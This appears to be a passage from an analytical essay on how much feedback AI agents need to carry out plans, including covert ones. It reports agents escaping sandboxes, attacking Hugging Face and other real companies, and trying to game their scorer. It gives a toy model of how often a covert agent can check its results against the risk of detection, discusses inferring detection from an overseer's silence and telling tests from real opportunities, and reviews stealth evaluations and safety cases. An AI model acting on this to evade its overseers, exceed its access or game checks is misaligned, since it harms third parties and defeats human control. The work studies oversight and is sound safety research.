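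These differences understate the effect. The researchers repeated the process for only five families of puzzles in each benchmark and left the other answers unchanged, so the gap within those five families must be larger. The independent search also used feedback, because the researchers scored every program on examples with known answers and kept the best one. The experiment therefore compares knowing only which attempt worked with also knowing why the others failed, and much of the value came from knowing which one worked.

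An agent carrying out a long plan can make up for poor feedback by trying many times, as long as something scores the attempts and failures do little harm. Both conditions hold for puzzles with known answers but often fail on a live system, where the first attempt may change the system or use up the only opportunity.

### Faults that agents could see and left in place

An agent can also have the information it needs and not use it. Tan and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user change the code while an agent was repairing it. When the agent reached the relevant part of the project, the user changed about seven lines in a way that conflicted with the repair and sent a message about the change. The user could do this up to three times in a run.

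The nine models' average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. When the simulated user instead made small changes that didn't conflict with the task, the average for seven of the models fell by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did little harm.

The researchers then examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63% of them, the conflicting code was still there at the end. Some of these agents may have noticed the conflict and deferred to the user, since the message told them who had made the change. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because all four models tested also did worse, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, when the code changed without any message. The agents could have opened the altered files at any time.

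Claude Opus 4.8 could still fail after noticing the conflict. In 79% of the failures that the researchers examined, it had changed or removed the user's code, but its replacement was often wrong. Taking more steps didn't reliably help either. On a set of longer tasks called DeepSWE, Opus 4.8 took about ten more steps per run when the user interfered, and its success rate fell from 56% to 46%.

Older models provide plainer examples. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs of SWE-agent with the same tools and the same task, a one-line fix to a function that was dropping digits from decimal numbers. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and checked it several times. With GPT-4, it found the right file but then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. The runs took 37 and 36 actions.

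Weaker models still get stuck in this way. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small models in six scaffolds and classified 1,100 failed runs. In 35% of them, the agent stalled, repeated actions that weren't working, or ran out of budget before finishing a repair. These labels are approximate, because two AI reviewers initially agreed on only 784 of the runs and a further check settled the rest.

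### Feedback that doesn't identify the cause

Sometimes the agent tries to respond to feedback but can't tell what to change. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs to build a 3D scene of a house with trees and cars around it. A person described what was wrong with the finished picture without seeing the code. The researchers tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs each, and none of the 30 runs produced an acceptable scene.

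In the clearest example, the program checked each tree for collisions with every other object, including the ground. A tree always touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time, and the picture showed no trees. After the person reported that objects were missing, the agent rewrote the code and left the house out of the collision check, so the trees appeared but overlapped the house. When the person reported the overlap, the agent put every object back into the check, and the trees disappeared again.

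Both comments were accurate, but each described a symptom that could have had many causes. The researchers then added one instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision check. In all three tests with this instruction, the agent produced an acceptable scene within three rounds.

The experiment shows that a single missing fact blocked the agent. It is weaker evidence that comments on pictures can't work in general, because it used one task, one evaluator and one family of models. The most detailed instructions also told the agent to check for collisions with all objects, so they contributed to the fault. An agent that could inspect its own run, as in Fly-by-Code, might have noticed that the program was running out of time and found the cause without the hint.

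An agent's own tests can be just as misleading. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small repair but that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten cases it made a sensible-looking change in the wrong part of the design, often treating a symptom rather than the cause. Its changes passed the tests it had chosen to run, so it got no feedback that would prompt it to keep looking.

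### Comparing models and scaffolds

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's success rate depended more on its model than on its scaffold, the software around the model. This suggests that developers can't control an agent's abilities mainly through the scaffold. Changing the model inside SWE-agent moved the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the scaffold around the same model made less difference, and the gap they report between scaffolds shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude.

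| Model | Success rate in each scaffold |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent 33.6%, OpenHands 53.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent 66.6%, OpenHands 70.4%, EPAM-AI 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands 78.3%, Sonar 79.2% |

The decline is less smooth than it looks from those three numbers. The 3.8-point gap is between SWE-agent and OpenHands, but in the same data Claude 4 Sonnet did 10.2 points better in a third scaffold, EPAM-AI, than in SWE-agent. The 0.9-point gap comes from a different pair of scaffolds. The gap seems to be shrinking, but two or three scaffolds per model are too few to show how fast.

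Trace2Eval reports a similar result for newer models. Shi and colleagues ran nine models in both Claude Code and OpenHands. A model's first-attempt score differed between the two by 3.6 points on average and by at most 8.9. Within Claude Code, the best and worst models were 15.8 points apart.

Zhao and colleagues found much larger effects with their small models. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by 28 to 44 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of 100 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in SWE-agent, where 95% of its failures were runs that stalled or ran out of budget. SWE-agent was joint best for another of the models, GLM-4.7-Flash, so it wasn't simply a bad scaffold. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers had reported nearly identical scores in three scaffolds, between 70.6% and 71.3%. Some of the 41-point gap is therefore probably due to settings that didn't suit the model, and tuning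 them might remove much of it.

The shrinking gap between scaffolds does not show that strong models need less feedback, because almost all of these scaffolds return the result of each command. The comparisons mostly measure how much the presentation of that feedback matters. The exception is Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault and writing a repair, in about four calls. The model can't choose what to read next, and in this test it couldn't run anything.

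In Agentless, the three small models solved 39, 23 and 17 of the 100 tasks. In their best interactive scaffolds, they solved 63, 51 and 54. These models therefore solved 24 to 37 more tasks with a well-matched loop, although this gain reflects being able to choose what to read as well as to run code. A badly matched loop could be worse than none. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 17 fewer tasks in SWE-agent than in Agentless and used several hundred times as many tokens per solved task.

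### When feedback pays

More feedback helped the agent in one of the Fly-by-Code tasks. The robot had to carry bottles and baskets across a hall in as few trips as possible, but nobody told the agent how much the robot could lift. The agent succeeded in 3 of 10 trials when it received only the log and final image, in 6 when it also had the step-by-step record, and in all 10 when it could run its own tests. In one trial, it tested a basket weighing 1.2 kg, and the robot would not lift it. The agent then regrouped the bottles into loads of at most 1.1 kg, which the robot carried.

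Feedback helped here because the agent lacked a local fact, the weight limit, the refused lift pointed to the cause, and the agent changed its plan in response. The value of feedback drops sharply if any of these conditions is missing. Running the tests adds little when reading the code has already supplied the local facts. The comments on the 3D scenes did not point to a cause, and many agents in SWE-Touch did not act on a conflict they could see.

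The amount of data matters much less. In another version of the weight-limit task, agents received all the raw video and logs and could examine them however they liked. Claude Opus 5 failed all ten trials, although it could have learned most of what it needed from a single refused lift. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did benefit from the raw data on this task.

To make a harmful plan harder by restricting feedback, a developer should identify which local facts the plan would depend on and which tools the agent could use to learn them. Blocking the network achieves little if the agent can read those facts in files. A better model may also find the relevant fact in data that its predecessor could not use.

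## Why does secrecy change how much an agent must see?

An agent that writes software can usually check the results of its work as often as it likes, and each check takes only time and tokens. A covert plan is harder because the agent needs detection feedback as well as progress feedback, and because somebody may notice it checking. Many systems record who opens a file as well as who changes it.

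### Fifty steps with somebody watching

Suppose the technician's birthday greeting is now a page of photographs and messages that takes 50 commands to set up. As in the 50-step repair, each command has a 95% chance of working. The owner also has a 1% chance of noticing each command, and if he notices any of them, the surprise is spoilt.

If she never sees any results, her chance of success is 0.95^50 × 0.99^50, or 4.7%. If she can see without risk whether each command worked, and retries each failure once, her chance is 52%. But if each look is another command with its own 1% risk, the owner has about twice as many opportunities to notice her, and her chance of success falls to 31%.

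Let p be the chance that a command works and q the chance that the owner misses it. The chance of getting through one step unnoticed is then:

- without looking: pq
- looking at no risk: pq × (1 + (1 − p)q)
- looking at the same risk as acting: pq² × (1 + (1 − p)q²)

Raising each of these to the 50th power gives the figures above. She could also look only now and then. If something had gone wrong, she could repeat the commands since her last look, but no more than once.

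| When she looks | Success with a 1% risk per action | Success with a 5% risk per action |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.7% | 0.59% |
| After every 10 commands | 21% | 1.3% |
| After every 5 commands | 29% | 1.7% |
| After every 2 commands | 35% | 1.2% |
| After every command | 31% | 0.41% |
| After every command, at no risk | 52% | 6.0% |

If each look has a 5% risk of exposing the plan, looking after every command is worse than acting blind. The two are equal at a risk of about 4.4%, just below the 5% chance that a command fails. Every look adds risk but helps only if the command has failed, so looking after every command stops being worthwhile when the risk per look is about as large as the chance of a failure.

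Accurate agents therefore gain less from looking. If only one in 400 of the technician's commands failed, she would succeed 53% of the time without looking, but just over a third of the time if she looked after every command, even at the 1% risk.

This is a toy model, and the risks of 1% and 5% are invented. Its results depend heavily on treating each action as a separate chance of discovery. Suppose instead that the owner either watches the whole session, with a probability of 39.5%, or doesn't watch at all. The blind plan still succeeds 4.7% of the time, but extra commands now add no risk, so an agent that checks the result of every command succeeds 53% of the time. The model also assumes that reading is as conspicuous as changing something. On many systems reading is less conspicuous, though an overseer can make it riskier by reviewing what an agent reads as well as what it changes. Finally,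 the model assumes that failed commands attract no more attention than successful ones, although error messages often do.

### What silence tells an agent

While she works, the technician would like to know whether the owner has already noticed. Usually her only evidence is that he has said nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has noticed, and that he would mention it half the time if he had. In 100 cases, he notices in ten and mentions it in five. He says nothing in the other 95, including five in which he has noticed. His silence therefore lowers the chance that he has noticed only from 10% to 5.3%. If he would never mention it, the chance stays at 10%.

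She starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether he knows, in the units Touchette and Lloyd use. Listening for a reaction gives her 0.19 bits on average if he speaks up half the time when he knows, and none if he never does. Part of that information comes from him speaking up, when it is too late to save the surprise.

Whether waiting helps depends on what kind of owner he is, which is another local fact she would need to know. If an owner who knows has a 50% chance of mentioning it each day, five silent days bring the chance that he has noticed down to 0.35%. But if half of all owners speak up at once and the other half never do, she learns no more from five silent days than from one. Asking him whether he has looked at the server lately might reveal whether he has noticed, but it might also prompt him to look.

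Overseers of AI agents have reasons to stay silent that the shop owner lacks. A security team that finds something suspicious may keep watching to learn how far it goes. Overseers may also not read the records until days later, and their silence before then is no evidence of what they will find.

### A real opportunity or a test?

An AI agent also has to judge whether its whole situation is a test its developers set up, because a mistake can spoil a covert plan. If it takes a test for a real situation, it shows its overseers what it would do. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may pass up its only opportunity or act carelessly on systems that matter, as some agents did in 2026.

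The more tests there are, the more accurate this judgement must be. Suppose a model meets 10,000 tempting situations, of which 9,900 are tests, and judges each situation correctly 90% of the time. It will identify 90 of the 100 real opportunities but also mistake 990 tests for real ones. If it acts whenever it thinks an opportunity is real, it will be acting in a test 11 times out of 12. With 99.9% accuracy, however, about 91% of the opportunities it judges to be real would be real. Developers can therefore make covert action risky by running many tests, unless models can recognise the tests almost perfectly.

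Researchers often measure test recognition by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A score of 0.95 is high, but it measures how well a model ranks transcripts, and a model with that score might still fail to pick out one real opportunity among a hundred tests.

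A model's output is a poor guide to what it has recognised. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models that don't reason before answering mention being in a test less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly act as if they were unaware of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that if a model doesn't mention a test, that is no evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Beam's developers compare how often the model mentions tests during safety evaluations and during ordinary use, which at least shows them which evaluations look contrived.

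Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. The models therefore hold information about the difference, but they may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that how well a model detects a test can differ substantially from how much that detection affects its behaviour. A model could likewise recognise a real opportunity and do nothing about it.

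### Covert actions in short scenarios

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how often models act covertly. Their paper, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes 26 test environments covering sabotage, cheating on tasks, misrepresenting facts and deliberately doing badly. The researchers gave the model a goal that conflicted with honesty in some environments but not in others.

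The researchers counted an action as covert only if the model's written reasoning made its intention unmistakable, and several of them spent days reading every flagged transcript to check this. A looser definition would have roughly doubled the rates. Their method would miss a model that acted covertly without writing down why.

The training that cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% also cut the rate of a smaller model, o4-mini, from 8.7% to 0.3%. The researchers first trained the models on examples of their own reasoning from written principles against deception, then rewarded honest actions. The training situations were much narrower than the test situations, so the models had learned something that carried over to new cases. When the researchers later trained a model further on coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power, its rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

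Part of the improvement may come from the models getting better at recognising tests. After the training, both models stated more often that someone was testing their honesty, in about 5% of cases. When the researchers deleted such statements from a model's reasoning and let it continue, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such statements into reasoning that had lacked them, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Reasoning about being tested therefore reduced covert actions but didn't prevent most of them.

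According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming lack basic scientific rigour and interpret cherry-picked results. The strict count and the deletion experiment partly address that criticism, because the count excludes actions that might have been accidents and the experiment tests a cause.

A greater limitation here is that the scenarios are short. With the toy model's 95% success rate and 1% risk of detection per step, a blind plan succeeds unnoticed 74% of the time over five steps, 54% over ten, and 4.7% over 50. An agent can therefore get through five to ten steps with hardly any feedback. Models in the tests sometimes chose to hide what they were doing, but the tests were too short to show how much a model would need to see to keep a secret over hundreds of actions.

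### Models instructed to be stealthy

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models' ability to pursue a hidden goal, rather than their inclination to do so. They explicitly told seven models from 2025 or earlier to pursue such a goal and measured how well they did, giving each model 50 attempts at each test.

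Five of the tests measured stealth, the ability to pursue a secret task while appearing to work on an official one. An automated monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. To pass, a model generally had to do better than the top half of the people who attempted the same test.

| Stealth test | Best result by a model | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an act of sabotage | 65 out of 100 | None |
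| Steering a person towards the wrong hiring decision | 45% success | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Breaking rules despite occasional checks | 49% of the maximum score | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Leaking information when an imperfect monitor reads every message | 15.5% success | None |
| Leaking information when a perfect monitor reads some messages | 35% success | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

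No model passed more than two of the five. The comparison with people is rough because only five people attempted the sabotage test and only 18 attempted the test with the imperfect monitor. The best of them averaged 76 points on the sabotage test, and people succeeded 56% of the time on the test with the imperfect monitor. In the hiring test, models did better than human saboteurs partly because they replied faster, so people relied on them more.

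In the two tests about leaking information, agents learned when the monitor had caught them and could try again. A real overseer could withhold that feedback, and in a real deployment the first discovery might end the plan. Even with this help, models often repeated an approach that had already failed. The rule-breaking test was the closest to a long plan, at around 100 turns, and no model did much better on it than a simple program that obeyed every rule.

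The other 11 tests measured situational awareness. In each, an agent on a simulated computer had a goal that it couldn't reach because of a limit in its own set-up that nobody had told it about. A model passed a test if it succeeded more than 20% of the time. Deep Think passed three of the tests, and four others were never solved by any model. Agents often failed because they didn't notice the limit or didn't try to change it. They rarely looked for the relevant settings, but their success rate rose dramatically when the researchers told them about those settings.

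### The argument from inability

Phuong and colleagues use these results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, which they define as the 95th percentile.
2. The tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
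3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it wants to.

They consider the second step sound as long as a model passes fewer than nine of the 11 awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. They support the first step by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

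*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) disputes both steps. It challenges the first by citing harm from single changes that passed ordinary controls without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

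Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have got the same change approved. But they matter here because a harmful one-step plan needs very little feedback. If the damage is done within 45 minutes, the agent also doesn't need to know whether anyone notices the next day. The argument that covert plans need a lot of observation applies to long plans, and an agent with access to a sufficiently powerful system might not need a long one.

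On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities on these particular tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in actual use. A deployed agent may have better tools, accumulated context, or information that the tests withheld. Such information could matter, since a single hint about the agent's settings had made a large difference in the awareness tests.

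A model may also fail a test because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Phuong and colleagues looked for the best prompts only for the Gemini models and reused them for the others, so they have less confidence in the other results. They also took no measures against sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose. Because of chance, a model that fails all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, by their 95% interval.

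Phuong and colleagues reply that they made the tests fairly easy so that failure would be informative. A model that fails an easy version with explicit instructions should also fail a harder one. The awareness results were also well below the threshold. The best model passed three of the 11 tests, and it would have passed only four with a pass mark of 10% instead of 20%.

This reply is convincing against the worry that better prompts would have added a few points, but less so against the possibility that a model was missing one fact that a real deployment would supply. Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, requires a model to recognise the test and hide its ability, which takes some of the skills in question. Sandbagging was therefore less likely in models that rarely noticed the limits on their own set-up, but this argument weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

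### Models of 2026

Newer models seem to use that recognition more often. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity in 43% of audit transcripts suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema points out that the card gives little detail about how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the other safety results.

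One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task whose flaws were less obviously a trap. The findings came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, if a model responds to the label, its honesty in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often said that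 it was in a test.

Google has changed how it handles the abilities that Phuong and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Framework Report* (2025) described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had made gains in that area and in machine learning research but considered the model too inconsistent, and it reached no new alert thresholds. In an April 2026 update to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", including one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out, without extra safeguards, that the model could significantly undermine human control.

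Google may still use a model that reaches the level, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for periodic assessments of the remaining risk. These assessments can take into account the model's inclinations and the safeguards around it, which may include monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

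## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

The stealth tests of 2025 gave each agent an invented secret and at most about 100 turns. In July 2026, hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI spent several days working on a plan nobody had given them and attacked another company's systems in the process. Anthropic and AISI soon reported smaller cases of their own. Nobody varied what the agents could see, because these incidents weren't experiments, but the records show what information the agents had, what they lacked and how they dealt with the gaps.

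### A test of hacking ability

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each task names a flaw, and the agent has to use it to retrieve secret data, called a flag, from a target computer. OpenAI uses the test to learn how good its models are at hacking and which safeguards they need before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the filters that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access. The agents could still install software through an internal service that they shared.

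Many of the tasks had no solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites the test designers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the named flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

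The first signs appeared during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. OpenAI cleared the board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service after an outage, and restarted its cyber tests the next day. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it while the first board existed, so deleting the messages would not have removed anything the model had learned from using them.

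OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the new board. By 13 July these agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One fact that no agent could check

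Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check the record of their actions to confirm that they had exploited the named flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept working for days after they had the right flag, and none of this work improved their scores.

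The mistake lasted because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agents had progress feedback, since every command returned a result, but no outcome feedback. An agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed without learning that it had, and it could not have told the others.

The amount of information mattered much less than whether it included the right fact. Whether the second check existed was a yes-or-no question, so the answer contained at most one bit of information, and a single score passed back to the board would have mostly settled it. Instead, METR estimates that attempts to get round the imagined check took up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July.

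The false belief made agents avoid information. They reasoned that the scorer would disqualify an agent if the flag appeared in its record before the agent had exploited the flaw. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

Having hundreds of agents did not correct the error. They ran on two models and relied on the same paper, so they tended to make the same mistakes, just as the 50 instructions in the technician's letter all depend on one belief about the server.

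### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets partly got around the gap by arranging for a little information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. This didn't help the agent that did it, and a mistake could interrupt the scoring and make it fail. METR counted 351 such messages, about one in 180 of the messages on the board, excluding files.

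The results were meagre. On 9 July, several agents raised false alarms while testing their arrangements and apologised to the others. The first genuine signals showed little more than that scoring had begun. Further attempts failed on 10 July. On 11 July, about a dozen agents offered suggestions and files to one volunteer, whose experiment then revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. METR found signs of a more ambitious attempt after that, but ran out of time to find out how it went.

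The agent that first proposed these experiments decided against running its own and removed it minutes before submitting. It put the risk to its task at more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%, while the experiment could help only in the less than 5% of cases where the calculated flag was wrong. The decision was sensible, and it involved the same comparison the technician faces when each look at the server might expose her secret.

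Other agents went ahead under pressure. Recruiters told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose, and one agent with a very large budget left concluded that it would be rational to sacrifice its run. That reasoning assumed a check that didn't exist. An agent that gave up its run because it believed it had already failed might still have passed by submitting the flag.

In one experiment, an agent agreed to try to force its own sandbox to restart and promised to report back. When it had said nothing for about ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that the agent's record does end right after the attempt. Because the agent had promised to report, its silence gave the others information that an overseer's silence would not.

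By 13 July the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. They might have got further with more time. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why.

### One discovery, hundreds of users

Through the board, one agent's result became feedback for hundreds of others. Most of what an agent learned would otherwise have been lost when its run ended.

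On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online, and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's systems. A second agent repeated the result and posted a confirmation. Hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing to join in, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from this first foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

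Sharing matters because it lets agents combine discoveries that one agent would almost never make alone. Suppose an attack needs five discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone will make all five about once in 10 billion attempts. Among 700 agents, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%. If they share everything, their chance of having all five is 99.6%.

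The calculation exaggerates the benefit of sharing, because copies of the same model tend to try the same things and miss the same things, and real agents also have to notice the useful message among thousands of others. But sharing would help enormously even if the true figures were much less favourable.

The board also let agents keep information and pass it on. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to direct much of the work, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received jobs that traced back to it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in a closed sandbox, which is level 3 on the scale of access. Within about two days of the restart, some had live access to outside systems (level 4) and contact with hundreds of other agents (level 5).

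METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but says this is hard to confirm without more experiments.

The agents sometimes shared wrong information. After two large waves of sandbox restarts, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at that time. The agents also could not confirm who had written a message until 13 July, when some began to sign theirs. After that, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

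### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. But a month later, METR found that learning how the scorer worked seems to have mattered more to the agents than obtaining solutions, and that many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The model marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail and says the two motives are often hard to tell apart. In its August account, OpenAI still names looking up solutions as a primary driver.

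If METR is right, much of the attack was a search for the outcome feedback that the test withheld. The lack of feedback kept the agents from reaching their goal, but it also gave them a reason to look for the information in places they had no permission to enter, and this harmed a company unconnected with the test. The search failed, and agents that looked for a link between Hugging Face and the computers running their tasks found none.

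### Three alerts before anyone understood

The agents were not quiet. The table sets what they did beside what OpenAI noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first request for help | Nothing at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, one team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
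| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service and explored the network | An alert led staff to ExploitGym, but they advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | A second alert led to an investigation and a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Set up the new board and regained internet access | Nothing at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, which then shut them out | Nothing at the time |
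| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A third alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

The agents' own exploration or heavy traffic triggered each alert, so gathering information did expose them, as in the toy model of the 50-step greeting. But in the toy model, being noticed once ends the plan. The June alert changed nothing, and the July outage interrupted the agents for only a few days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

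OpenAI did not suspect its own agents even after Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It connected the two events on 20 July, 69 days after the first message.

To stop a plan in time, overseers have to see a sign of it and understand what the sign means. OpenAI had signs from late May. A covert plan may therefore survive considerable exposure if overseers treat each sign as an isolated fault, and an agent that expected to be stopped at the first alert would overestimate its risk.

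The agents were also poor at reading signs of detection. After catching them, Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July. One agent saw an error message, suspected maintenance, then decided that the service was probably overloaded and chose to wait until it recovered.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI was testing the system on a case whose outcome it already knew, which is easier than recognising a new kind of behaviour for the first time.

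### Signs that Anthropic's models explained away

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests for models that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

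These models had enough feedback to see the systems they reached and what happened to those systems, but most misjudged what they were looking at or what it meant for their task.

| Model | What it did | How it read the signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target | Recognised each time that the systems were real and carried on |
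| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems | Suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Assumed they were simulated, later realised one was real, and stopped |

Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real, which it was. It then took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct. The package was public for about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company. The package collected login details there and sent them back, and the model used them to go further into the company's systems. Automatic scanners were installing the package by then,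 but the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

A model's initial confidence that it is in a simulation can explain why so much evidence had so little effect. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation because its developers have told it so. It then sees something ten times as likely on a real system as in a simulated one. The chance that the system is real rises from 0.1% to 1%. It would take three independent signs of this strength to raise it to 50%.

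But Anthropic points out that the designers of these tests fill them with realistic details. A model that knows this may think that every sign of a real environment is just as likely to appear in a simulation. More feedback then wouldn't change its mind, because it would expect to see the same signs either way.

Anthropic saw no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems at least partly fair for Mythos 5's run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real. In two of its four runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model stopped without being asked, but the three models faced different situations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether newer models behave better.

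None of these runs was a covert plan, yet they went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected anything. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after its review began, so the evidence was easy to find once somebody looked.

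Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate does not estimate how often a model would attack real systems if it had the chance, because the review covered every run that might have had internet access, and a model that solved its task inside the simulation did not need to leave it.

### A maintainer who objected

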